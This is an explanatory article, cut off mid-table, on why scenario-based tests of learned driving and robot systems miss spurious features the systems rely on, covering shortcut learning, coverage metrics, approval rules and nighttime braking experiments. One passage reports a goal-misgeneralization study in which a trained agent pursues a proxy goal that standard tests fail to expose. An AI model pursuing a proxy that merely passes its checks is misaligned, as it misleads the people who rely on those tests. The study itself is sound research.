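# Coverage gaps in human-designed test scenarios for learned perception and control systems

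## What is tested, and what a test scenario is

Learned perception and control systems get their behaviour from training on data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Car makers use them to find pedestrians in camera images and, increasingly, to plan the car's path. Drones and robot arms can use them too. Before such a system goes into service, engineers test it on scenarios, which describe situations in ordinary human categories such as the type of road, the weather, the speed and who else is present. A coverage gap is a property of the input that affects the system's output but that these descriptions leave out or never vary separately from other properties. A system can therefore pass the whole test suite even though no test has examined a property that its output depends on.

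Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicle testing. Engineers used to test driver-assistance systems by driving them for a great many kilometres. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argued that this becomes too expensive as cars take over more of the driving, and that engineers should deliberately vary the situations instead. The field has largely accepted that view. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries, who described scenario-based testing as widely used.

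### Modular systems and end-to-end policies

A modular system splits driving into stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception stage typically relies on trained networks. It turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into what *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls a world model. This is usually a list of objects with properties such as position, speed and class. The later stages work from that list, so they can go wrong if perception underestimates a road user's speed, misses someone or labels a pedestrian as a cyclist.

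The list is also narrow. As Kapse points out, a detector typically passes on only a bounding box and a class label, so the planner may never receive information about whether the pedestrian is watching the traffic or a phone.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained function, called a policy, from sensor data to driving. ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989, was an early example. It took a 30-by-32 grid of camera pixels and an 8-by-32 grid of laser readings, passed them through a single hidden layer of 29 units and put out a steering curvature. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) defines a policy as a map π from sensor data and the car's own state to a trajectory X, where X_t is the planned position t seconds ahead. It compares six released policies over the 2.5 seconds of planning they have in common. Three are vision-language-action models (VLAs),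 which are policies built on a model that handles both images and text.

Some systems fall between the two designs. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes systems, such as UniAD, that keep recognisable perception and prediction stages but train them together under one shared objective. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise distinguishes VLAs that do everything in one model from dual systems, which use a slower vision-language model for reasoning and a fast planner for execution.

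A system is easier to test where its inputs are quantities that people have names for. The planner in a modular system takes positions, speeds and classes, which an engineer can write down and vary one by one, while an end-to-end policy takes pixels. A chief engineer in China similarly told Song and colleagues that explicit object-level models can often represent a traditional rule-based system, while newer learned systems depend on large amounts of raw sensor data. The modular design still has the difficulty of testing with pixels, because its perception network starts from them, but it confines that difficulty to one stage.

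### How training settles what the output depends on

One common way to make a driving policy is imitation learning. Engineers record expert drivers as pairs of an observation o and an action a. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average gap between the policy's output π(o) and a. This error doesn't take into account why the driver acted, so using any property of o that helps predict a will lower it, whether that property caused the action or only tends to occur with it.

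Suppose that in a fleet's recordings, nearly everyone who steps into the road uses a painted crossing, and the crossings nearly always have someone on them. The human drivers brake for the people. But the white stripes are large, high in contrast and almost always there when a driver brakes, so a policy that brakes for stripes reproduces the recordings about as well as one that brakes for people.

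A *decision variable* is a property of the input that the system's output depends on, whether or not its designers intended it. The stripes are a decision variable for this policy. They are also a *spurious feature*, a property that correlates with the right answer in the available data but is not a reason for it. Stripes are a reason to be watchful, but an empty crossing is no reason to stop, and a child who runs out between parked cars is a reason to stop even where there are no stripes. The learned rule "brake for stripes" is a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when an imitating policy relies on something correlated with the expert's action instead of on what caused the action.

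In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended cue. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned this particular shortcut, so what a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

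A person can see location and might think to check it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a property that people generally cannot see, the JPEG compression of a photograph. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and recompressed every training image, using the class's own setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a network at each of several values of p. As p rose, the compression setting interfered more with the network's classification of what the picture showed. At high p, accuracy dropped on the original test images but rose on test images with the same class-by-class compression.

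The effect depends on the strength of the correlation. Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Stojnić and colleagues measured a natural link of 0.255 for camera settings such as aperture and exposure in a large set of captioned web photographs. These numbers come from image-recognition networks and do not carry over to driving, but the mechanism plausibly does, since a driving policy also learns by reducing error on whatever data its makers have.

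Theory gives some reason to expect training to favour the simple cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a simplified case in which the true rule depends on whether two inputs differ, while a spurious feature predicts the answer in a simple linear way. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, the network learns the spurious feature first, though real networks are far more complex than this model.

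### Scenarios at three levels

A *scene* is a snapshot of the road, everyone on it and how they relate to one another. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over time. Menzel and colleagues noticed that people in one development project need scenarios for incompatible purposes, since safety experts want sentences they can discuss and a simulator needs numbers. They therefore described the same scenario at three levels.

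The *functional* scenario is written in words. A car drives along a two-lane city street by day. A pedestrian ahead of the car steps off the kerb onto a marked crossing and walks to the other side.

The *logical* scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The car's speed might range from 20 to 50 km/h, its distance from the crossing when the pedestrian steps off from 10 to 60 metres, and the pedestrian's walking speed from 0.8 to 2 metres per second. The engineer may attach probabilities to the ranges.

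The *concrete* scenario picks one value from each range, say 40 km/h, 20 metres and 1.4 metres per second. These values determine how hard the test is. A car that holds its speed reaches the crossing after 1.8 seconds, when the pedestrian is 2.5 metres from the kerb and roughly in front of the car. Yang and colleagues grade such situations by the braking they require, v²/(2(d − 2)) for speed v and distance d. Here that is about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well within an ordinary car's ability. If the car starts 60 metres away instead, the scenario's description in words stays the same, but the pedestrian has already crossed a seven-metre road when the car arrives.

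*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) puts this in mathematical form. A concrete scenario is a function from time to scenes. A logical scenario is a function that maps each point in a parameter space X to a concrete scenario, where each point is a list of n numbers. In the crossing example, n is 3. Every other property of the scene, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the height of the sun or the state of the paint, still has some value when the test runs. In a simulator, that value comes from the default settings and the stock of 3D models, and on a test track it comes from the dummy and the day's weather. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes that a logical scenario cannot fully reflect its functional one, because nobody can list all the relevant parameters.

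These terms are used more loosely than their definitions allow. Neurohr and colleagues found that "concrete scenario" is used for both the settings before a run and the full record of movements after it. The two differ because the settings don't include what the car under test will do. They also describe a type added later, the *abstract* scenario, which states conditions, such as that at some moment the pedestrian is in the car's lane and less than 20 metres away. Software then finds scenarios that meet those conditions.

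### Pass marks, operating limits and feedback

According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a scenario becomes a test case when someone adds pass/fail criteria. The rule that decides whether a run passes is called the *test oracle*. For the crossing, an engineer could use a measure from Yang and colleagues, which takes the distance between the car and the pedestrian at each moment and subtracts 1.0 metre for half the car's width and 0.4 metres for the person. The run would fail if the result ever reached zero. A stricter oracle might require the result to stay at or above one metre. Both oracles depend only on the outcome, so they can't distinguish a car that stopped for the pedestrian from one that stopped for the stripes.

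No maker can test a system in every situation, so makers usually limit the conditions in which they declare it fit to operate, for example to certain roads, certain weather or daylight only. These conditions are the system's *operational design domain* (ODD). Zhang and colleagues called limiting the ODD in this way the most common approach in the highly automated vehicles then on the road, but said they knew of no method for defining an ODD completely. Even within an ODD, there are too many situations to list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets a more modest first requirement, that the tests cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. To decide which scenarios are essential, engineers sort situations by listed attributes into a *scenario taxonomy*. They then report *coverage*, the share of the taxonomy's categories or combinations that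 the tests exercise.

Tests also differ in whether the system's output affects what it sees next. *Open-loop* testing runs the system on recorded data and scores its output. It is cheap, and it lets engineers run any number of perception algorithms on the same recordings, as Hoss and colleagues note. But if the recording shows a human driver slowing in time for the crossing, a policy that would have braked a second late still receives images from the car that slowed in time. In *closed-loop* testing, the outputs control the car, often in a simulator, so if the policy brakes late, the next image shows the pedestrian closer. Small errors can then compound until the policy is in a situation that its expert drivers never got into and that is therefore missing from its training data. Xu and colleagues see the field moving towards closed-loop benchmarks for such reasons. Open-loop tests are still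 used partly because a faithful simulator of a new city is expensive, and a company may not want to build one before choosing between policies.

After the tests have run, engineers can break the results down into *slices*, which are subsets of test cases that share a property, such as all those at night. Engineers use them to see whether errors cluster around that property. In the stripes example, the useful slice would be the cases in which people cross where there is no paint. An engineer can select those cases directly only if someone recorded whether each case had paint.

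### Two sets of variables

When the engineer runs the crossing test on the stripes policy, they vary the car's speed, its distance and the pedestrian's pace, through hundreds of combinations if necessary. Every run takes place on a marked crossing, because the functional scenario included one, and the car stops every time.

A marked crossing is a sensible place to test for pedestrians, and the three parameters are the ones that make the situation hard for a human driver. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) finds that lists of corner cases, the rare and difficult situations that an automated car has to handle, are also based on examples that people find difficult and take no account of what the training data contain. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had automated systems on the road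 that worked only in traffic jams. The practitioners who spoke to Song and colleagues also reported no established method for telling when their scenarios cover enough.

Testers use experience, regulations and road data to choose which properties to vary in the tests. Training determines which properties affect the system's output, based on what reduces its error on the recordings. Neither process ensures that the two sets of properties match.

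## How scenario taxonomies are built and coverage is measured

Building a scenario catalogue requires choosing which situations to include and which attributes to describe them by. The choice of attributes matters more for the coverage figure, because gaps in an attribute that nobody listed do not lower it.

### Sources of scenarios

Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, starts with the rule that an automated vehicle must not cause accidents that are foreseeable and preventable. Balcombe identifies foreseeable scenarios from accident data, risk assessment, developers' experience and software that varies key parameters. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed named mostly the same sources and added standards and regulations.

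Risk assessment works from the top down. Specialists start with a harm, such as hitting a pedestrian at a crossing, and work back to circumstances that could lead to it. They might think of a parked van that hides the kerb, or a wet road that lengthens the braking distance. This can identify situations that no one has recorded, but only if a specialist thinks of them.

A crash typology starts instead from what has gone wrong for human drivers. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses one from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), a study that put instruments in vehicles to record how people drive. The paper gives the total as 95 conflict types, though the groups in its table add up to 96. The types mostly describe geometry. For example, 17 are rear-end conflicts, 8 involve a vehicle turning across another's path, and 5 involve leaving the road on the right.

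Yildiz and colleagues turned this typology into a checklist for recorded driving. Software extracts a clip of about ten seconds wherever onboard measurements such as deceleration suggest that something interesting happened, and people mark which conflict types the clip contains. Because this labelling is expensive, they trained a vision-language model to imitate it. They then trained a small network, SCOUT, to predict that model's labels from features that the vehicle's perception system has already computed. This reduces the cost of labelling but makes the coverage measurement depend on the system under test, because SCOUT cannot label a property that the perception features do not capture.

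Engineers can also search recordings for patterns of movement. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes a scenario category, described in words, from the individual scenarios in it, described with numbers. In the "cut-in" category, for example, another vehicle changes lane and becomes the one directly ahead. Software can find every cut-in in a set of trajectories, which gives the catalogue realistic speeds and gaps and some idea of how common each category is. But the catalogue then includes only events that happened during recording. One interviewee told Song and colleagues about continually adding generated scenarios to road data for this reason, while another warned that scenarios from optimisers or generative models can become unlike real traffic.

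### Layers, attribute lists and triggering conditions

PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, developed ways to approve automated motorway driving. It popularised a description of the scene in six layers:

1. The road itself, including its geometry and surface.
2. Fixed traffic infrastructure, such as signs and barriers.
3. Temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks.
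4. Road users and other movable objects, with their manoeuvres.
5. The environment, including weather and light.
6. Digital information, such as map data and radio messages between vehicles.

Engineers can use the layers as a checklist when describing a scenario. For a pedestrian crossing, an engineer will probably list the road markings under one of the first two layers and the pedestrian under the fourth. Listing them separately can help engineers catch a policy that brakes for the stripes rather than the pedestrian, but the layer model doesn't require them to vary the two independently. It also doesn't specify how much detail to give each item. "Pedestrian" may be a single entry, or it may include height, clothing and posture.

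Attribute lists for the operational design domain (ODD) similarly classify operating conditions. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, and ISO 34504 provides matching tags for scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using the two together, so that each scenario tag corresponds to something in the declared ODD. A companion framework for safety evaluation is narrower, with guidance that applies to limited-access highways, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

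ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, starts with how systems fail. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as specified and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is then a *triggering condition*, a condition in the scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour.

The standard divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developers know about them:

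| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its ODD. They shrink area 3 by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, which move into area 2 once found. For the policy that brakes for stripes, a pedestrian on an unpainted road is a triggering condition that belongs in area 3 until someone tests or suspects it. Ordinary coverage formulas count only listed items, so they don't measure the size of area 3, although some statistical methods try to estimate how many scenario types remain unseen.

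### Single values, pairs and larger combinations

Once there is a list, the simplest coverage figure is the share of its values that occur in at least one test. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, write it for one dimension d, such as weather, as

Cov_d(T) = |{φ_d(τ) : τ ∈ T} ∩ Ω_d| / |Ω_d|

Here T is the set of test runs, φ_d(τ) is the value that run τ has in dimension d, and Ω_d is the set of values to be covered in that dimension. If Ω_d for weather contains clear, rain, fog and snow, and the runs include all but snow, weather coverage is 3/4.

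Pairwise coverage applies the same calculation to two dimensions at a time. For dimensions d and e, it is the number of distinct value pairs (φ_d(τ), φ_e(τ)) that occur in the runs, divided by the number of eligible pairs. For example, four kinds of weather and four kinds of road give 16 pairs, and a suite that includes runs in rain and runs on motorways may still have no run on a motorway in rain.

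The argument for covering only pairs of attribute values is that there are far fewer of them than full combinations. Suppose the catalogue has ten attributes with four values each. A test takes one value of each attribute, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different tests, which would take almost two years of continuous simulation at one minute each. There are only 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each choice has 16 value pairs. That makes 720 pairs in total, and each test covers 45 of them.

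| Values taken together | Items to cover | Items in one test | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The lower limit is not always reachable. For ten attributes, no set of 16 tests covers all 720 pairs of listed values from different attributes, but known constructions cover them with 28 of the more than one million possible tests.

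Pairwise testing helps find shortcuts because it covers every pair of values from different attributes, including pairs that seem unnatural. If "crossing markings" is one attribute, with "none" among its values, and "who is crossing" is another, then the suite must include at least one pedestrian on unpainted road. An engineer choosing thirty sensible scenarios by hand could easily leave that case out, because pedestrians and painted crossings usually go together.

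A suite of 28 tests leaves out mostly combinations of three or more conditions. It contains at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 of the 7,680 triples, or less than 44 per cent. If a system misses pedestrians only when it is dark, the road is wet and the pedestrian is wearing a black coat, the suite may well contain each pair of those conditions without containing all three together. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, which is practical in simulation but less so on a test track with a dummy.

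Each listed value also stands for a range. A test at 40 km/h may count as covering "30 to 50 km/h" even if the system would fail at 48. Some combinations are impossible or nearly impossible, and engineers have to remove them from the list or accept a coverage figure below 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues note, for example, that cut-ins are far less likely on a single-lane road. Pairwise testing also combines only the listed attributes. If crossing markings are not among the ten, the suite can cover all 720 pairs using only painted crossings.

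Cui and colleagues merge the two kinds of coverage into one score:

Cov(T) = α Σ_d w_d Cov_d(T) + (1 − α) Cov_pair(T)

The weights w_d add up to 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between single values and pairs. The score depends heavily on α. In the example with ten attributes, four tests can cover all 40 single values but at most 180 of the 720 pairs. Four tests that reach that maximum score 0.625 with α at 0.5 and 0.925 with α at 0.9, although they miss three quarters of the pairs. Separate figures for single values and pairs are more useful to a reader who wants to know what the suite contains.

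### Requested and realised conditions

The formulas assume that a test contains the conditions the engineer requested. This is reasonable for a conventional simulator, but less so for the world models that Cui and colleagues study, which are learned simulators that generate the surroundings as the car drives. An engineer may request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles.

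They therefore count coverage at three stages. Requested coverage records what the tester asked for, realised coverage records what occurred in the run, and valid realised coverage keeps only runs that are plausible, not duplicates and not artefacts of the generator. If Ω_req is the set of requested conditions and Ω_valid is the set that valid runs support, then

C_valid = |Ω_valid ∩ Ω_req| / |Ω_req|

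The main experiment consisted of 360 requests to DriveArena, a generative driving simulator, using two planners and six prompt conditions. The simulator fully realised 304 of the requests and partly realised the other 56. It also fully realised 74 of a further 80 requests along different routes. A tester who only counted prompts would have recorded every request as covered.

Cui and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop testing. A tester may end a campaign when, over a recent window of runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, few new kinds of valid failure have appeared and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small. The rate of artefacts must also be low, and no required condition can be missing. The rule makes the decision to stop explicit, but the tester chooses the tolerances.

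Their six dimensions are the ODD, the type of interaction, the level of risk, the behaviour, the failure mode and the validity of the run. Several of these describe what happened during the run rather than what the system faced at the start. Coverage of failure modes rises when a planner fails in a new way, so it partly measures how much the campaign has uncovered. Other researchers count the network units that the tests activate. An engineer cannot learn from any of these figures which properties of the scene changed the planner's output.

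### Covering an ODD and covering the recordings

de Gelder and colleagues separate two questions that the word "coverage" tends to run together. One is whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD. The other is whether the scenario categories cover what is in the driving data, so that nothing important in the recordings goes unlabelled.

Their metric for the ODD uses tags. N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and n is the number of examples that the engineer wants of each combination:

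Coverage_Tag(n) = Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Suppose there are two categories, "pedestrian crosses" and "cut-in", and two tags, "night" and "rain". The pedestrian category has 12 scenarios at night and 3 in rain, and the cut-in category has 10 at night and 40 in rain. With n = 10, the sum is 10 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 33 out of a possible 40, so coverage is 82.5 per cent. The minimum in the formula stops the 40 rainy cut-ins from making up for the missing rainy pedestrians. With n = 1, coverage is 100 per cent. Neither figure depends on whether any pedestrian crossed on a rainy night, because the metric pairs tags with categories, not with each other.

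Three more metrics address the recordings. Time-based coverage asks how much of the recorded time falls within some scenario. If M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at time t, then

Coverage_T(n) = Σ_t min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of time points)

Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users who appear in at least one scenario. The engineer defines "relevant", for example as coming within a certain distance of the car. This metric counts another car as covered even if it drives right alongside for ten seconds and becomes part of a scenario only once it is far ahead. The fourth metric, actor-over-time coverage, accounts for timing. For each relevant road user, it measures the share of the relevant time during which they appear in at least one scenario, then averages these shares.

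de Gelder and colleagues tried all four on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated nearly 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test, and searched for ten scenario categories with 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100 per cent at n = 10. The rarest combination was a lane change with a vehicle behind while some surrounding vehicle moved to the right, which occurred 12 times. At n = 100 it would contribute only 0.12 of a full entry.

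The 18 tags describe the type, position, speed and movement of nearby vehicles, but not weather, light or road surface. De Gelder and colleagues say that engineers can use other sets of tags for those, so the omission is not an error in the method. However, a report of "100 per cent tag coverage" means little unless it also lists the tags.

Time-based coverage was about 75 per cent. In the remaining quarter of the time, there was no other vehicle, or none that matched any of the ten categories. The researchers point out that adding a category called "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would bring the figure to 100 per cent. Replacing the whole catalogue with "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would do the same, and neither change would require more driving data. Actor-based coverage was complete for vehicles in the same lane within 10 metres ahead, but it dropped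 when the researchers included neighbouring lanes, partly because no category had a main role for a vehicle two lanes away.

Coarse categories are attractive, though, because they can make full coverage both measurable and achievable. De Gelder and colleagues build on earlier work in which a coverage metric must give a percentage and 100 per cent must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven can't be turned into a percentage because there is no total to divide by, and concrete scenarios can't all be covered because there are practically infinitely many. A metric that meets both requirements has to count categories, and people decide what those categories are.

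The same researchers distinguish coverage from *completeness*, which is whether the data are missing anything. If the recording equipment lost some road users' trajectories, coverage could still be high because those road users would also be missing from the total. False detections can also inflate the coverage figure. The researchers leave open how to measure completeness, what coverage value is good enough, and how well a declared ODD matches the conditions the vehicle will meet.

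### What approval rules ask for

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. A companion Global Technical Regulation is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. Each of those countries would start its own process for taking the text into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

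In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum that the UN rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* record. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The maker therefore has to justify its choice of scenarios, and an assessor has to judge whether the justification holds and can also run confirmatory tests.

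How far an assessor may go beyond the maker's scenarios was under discussion in spring 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed that assessors could identify scenarios missing from the maker's evidence and ask for tests of them. They could also ask for variations in initial conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions, including at the edge of the ODD or outside it. The requests would have to be reasonable and within what the maker's test tools can do. GlobalAutoRegs also reports a related European Commission proposal on confirmatory tests, under which assessors may draw on the description of the system, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case.

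There is no record that the SAE proposal has passed. It appears to be meant for a draft guidance document that explains the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the responsible working party asked in September that the Forum consider the draft in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. Even if adopted, the guidance would have limited force, because GlobalAutoRegs describes it as supporting the regulation "without introducing new obligations". The published summary of the last changes to the regulation itself, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), mentions fallback requirements and data recording but no new provision on test scenarios.

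EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more specific. It combines prescribed scenarios with documentation from the manufacturer. Slides from DG GROW, the European Commission's department for industry, list scenarios such as turning, crossing and motorway entry, and mention an appendix on generating further scenarios that suit the ODD.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. It adds an annex for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, and makes it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers. Other uses remain limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The annex lists basic test cases, and the maker selects those relevant to the car's ODD. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can require additional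 scenarios from within the ODD. The provisions on selecting tests set no coverage percentage.

Such a rule can leave much to the maker. In one test, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in eight positions, including behind a curve, in a parking space and near the top and bottom of ramps. The annex defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the maker specifies it. The positions vary the geometry thoroughly, but the listed variations do not include the object's appearance or the garage's lighting. The authority may ask for tests with additional conditions, so it could check whether a system relies on, say, the contrast between clothing and floor, but nothing in the annex would give it particular reason to suspect this.

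### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Interviews that Song and colleagues published in July 2026 give some idea of what happens inside companies. The nine participants, who had 2 to 14 years in industry, were testers, engineers, managers and one researcher. They worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and followed nine open questions. Song and colleagues grouped the answers into themes without fixing the categories in advance, and participants could correct their transcripts.

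The participants described several ways to decide that a stage of testing was finished. Two used performance and coverage measures to see whether they needed more tests. One compared results with requirements the team had set before the campaign. Two looked for a kind of saturation, in which the car keeps behaving as expected as it covers more kilometres, and one of these two released systems in steps, each with a mileage target. Two said they relied on engineering experience when the stopping point was unclear. Time and money could also limit how much they tested.

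None of this was an established method for judging when scenario coverage is sufficient. The participants did know how to expand a catalogue. One suggested combining road data with AI-assisted generation to find unexpected combinations, and another sorted a growing collection by environmental and driving conditions. Such work can fill empty categories in a taxonomy and sometimes add new ones, but a team can't use it to determine how many categories are still missing.

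The researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through their contacts and relied on what participants said about their work, so the study cannot show how common each practice is. But six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees, so the lack of a method is probably not limited to small firms with few resources.

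## Why full coverage of a taxonomy can miss what the system uses

Coverage figures do not show which properties the system's output depends on. Adding more tests of the same kind does not always help, because a system that has learned a wrong rule can still pass all of them.

### Rules that pass the same tests

Let c be the proper cause of an action and s a spurious feature. For the car at the crossing, c is 1 if someone is in its path and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if the road has painted stripes and 0 otherwise. The table shows what the car does under three rules that a policy might have learned, of which "Brake for people" is the correct one.

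| Someone in path (c) | Stripes (s) | "Brake for people" | "Brake for stripes" | "Brake for people on stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| 0 | 0 | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| 1 | 0 | brakes | drives on | drives on |
| 0 | 1 | drives on | brakes | drives on |

Suppose half the tests have a person on a painted crossing and the other half have an empty, unpainted road. Then s and c always match, and the car brakes in the same tests under all three rules, however many speeds and distances the engineer tries.

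Suppose that every test uses a painted crossing, with people on some and nobody on others, so that s is constant. The first empty crossing exposes "brake for stripes", because the car brakes when nobody is there. But "brake for people on stripes" still agrees with the correct rule in every test, and only a test with a person on unpainted road would expose it. A system can therefore depend on a property that never varies in the tests without the tests revealing it.

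A test separates two rules only if they lead to different actions in it. To separate a rule that uses only c from one that uses only s, the engineer needs a test in which c and s disagree. The same is true in closed-loop testing, because two policies that take the same action at every step also receive the same next image, so their runs stay identical.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the condition as an equation for robot control. It splits an observation into a core feature u, such as the shape and position of the object to pick up, and a shortcut feature v, such as the texture of the background. The intended policy satisfies P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning that for a fixed u, changing v does not change the probability of any action a. Checking this takes at least two tests with the same u and different v, so a suite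 that pairs each u with only one v cannot detect a violation.

The same problem arises when a policy learns from rewards instead of expert recordings. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. A maze is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for reaching the corner without being optimal for reaching the cheese. If a share α of the training mazes are distinguishing and the total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most α in average reward. Training that stops within α of the best possible average can therefore end with that policy. In the experiments, standard training kept producing corner-seeking mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing.

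Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that search for mazes on which the mouse does badly and train it on them. These methods still worked when distinguishing mazes were much rarer. When the original set contained none, the search could help only if it could edit an existing maze into a distinguishing one. Testing has the same limit, because software that searches over speeds and distances at a painted crossing will never produce an unpainted one.

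### A full grid with one outfit

Suppose a team varies five attributes in its pedestrian tests: lighting (daylight, a lit street at night or an unlit street at night), four kinds of weather, five speeds, two crossing directions and two sizes of dummy. The team runs all 240 combinations (3 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 2) and the system passes every test, but all the dummies wear matt clothing.

Coverage is 100 per cent whether the team counts single values, pairs or full combinations. If the system fails to react to people in reflective clothing, none of the 240 tests will show it. Suppose someone then adds clothing to the list, with the values "matt" and "reflective". The same tests now give lower figures:

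| Items counted | Clothing not listed | Clothing listed |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 16 of 16 (100%) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Pairs of values | 99 of 99 (100%) | 115 of 131 (88%) |
| Full combinations | 240 of 240 (100%) | 240 of 480 (50%) |

Only five more tests are needed to cover the missing pairs. All five use reflective clothing, one at each speed, and together they include every value of the other attributes at least once. Even with a much longer list of attributes, the number of tests can stay small. Ten tests can include every pair of values from as many as 126 two-valued attributes, although a failure would be hard to trace with so many attributes changing at once. Thinking to include clothing as an attribute is harder than adding the tests.

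### The reflective-clothing experiment

Clothing affects some real braking systems. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h at night while an adult dummy moved across the road. Light towers were used to set the average light level at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

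The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The pattern of the strips helps human drivers recognise the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey report that the dummy crossed from the near side in some trials and from the far side in others. With low beams, the combinations of direction, lighting and outfit made 24 conditions, and two more conditions used high beams. Each car had up to three trials per condition.

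IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. With low beams, the results were:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
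| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
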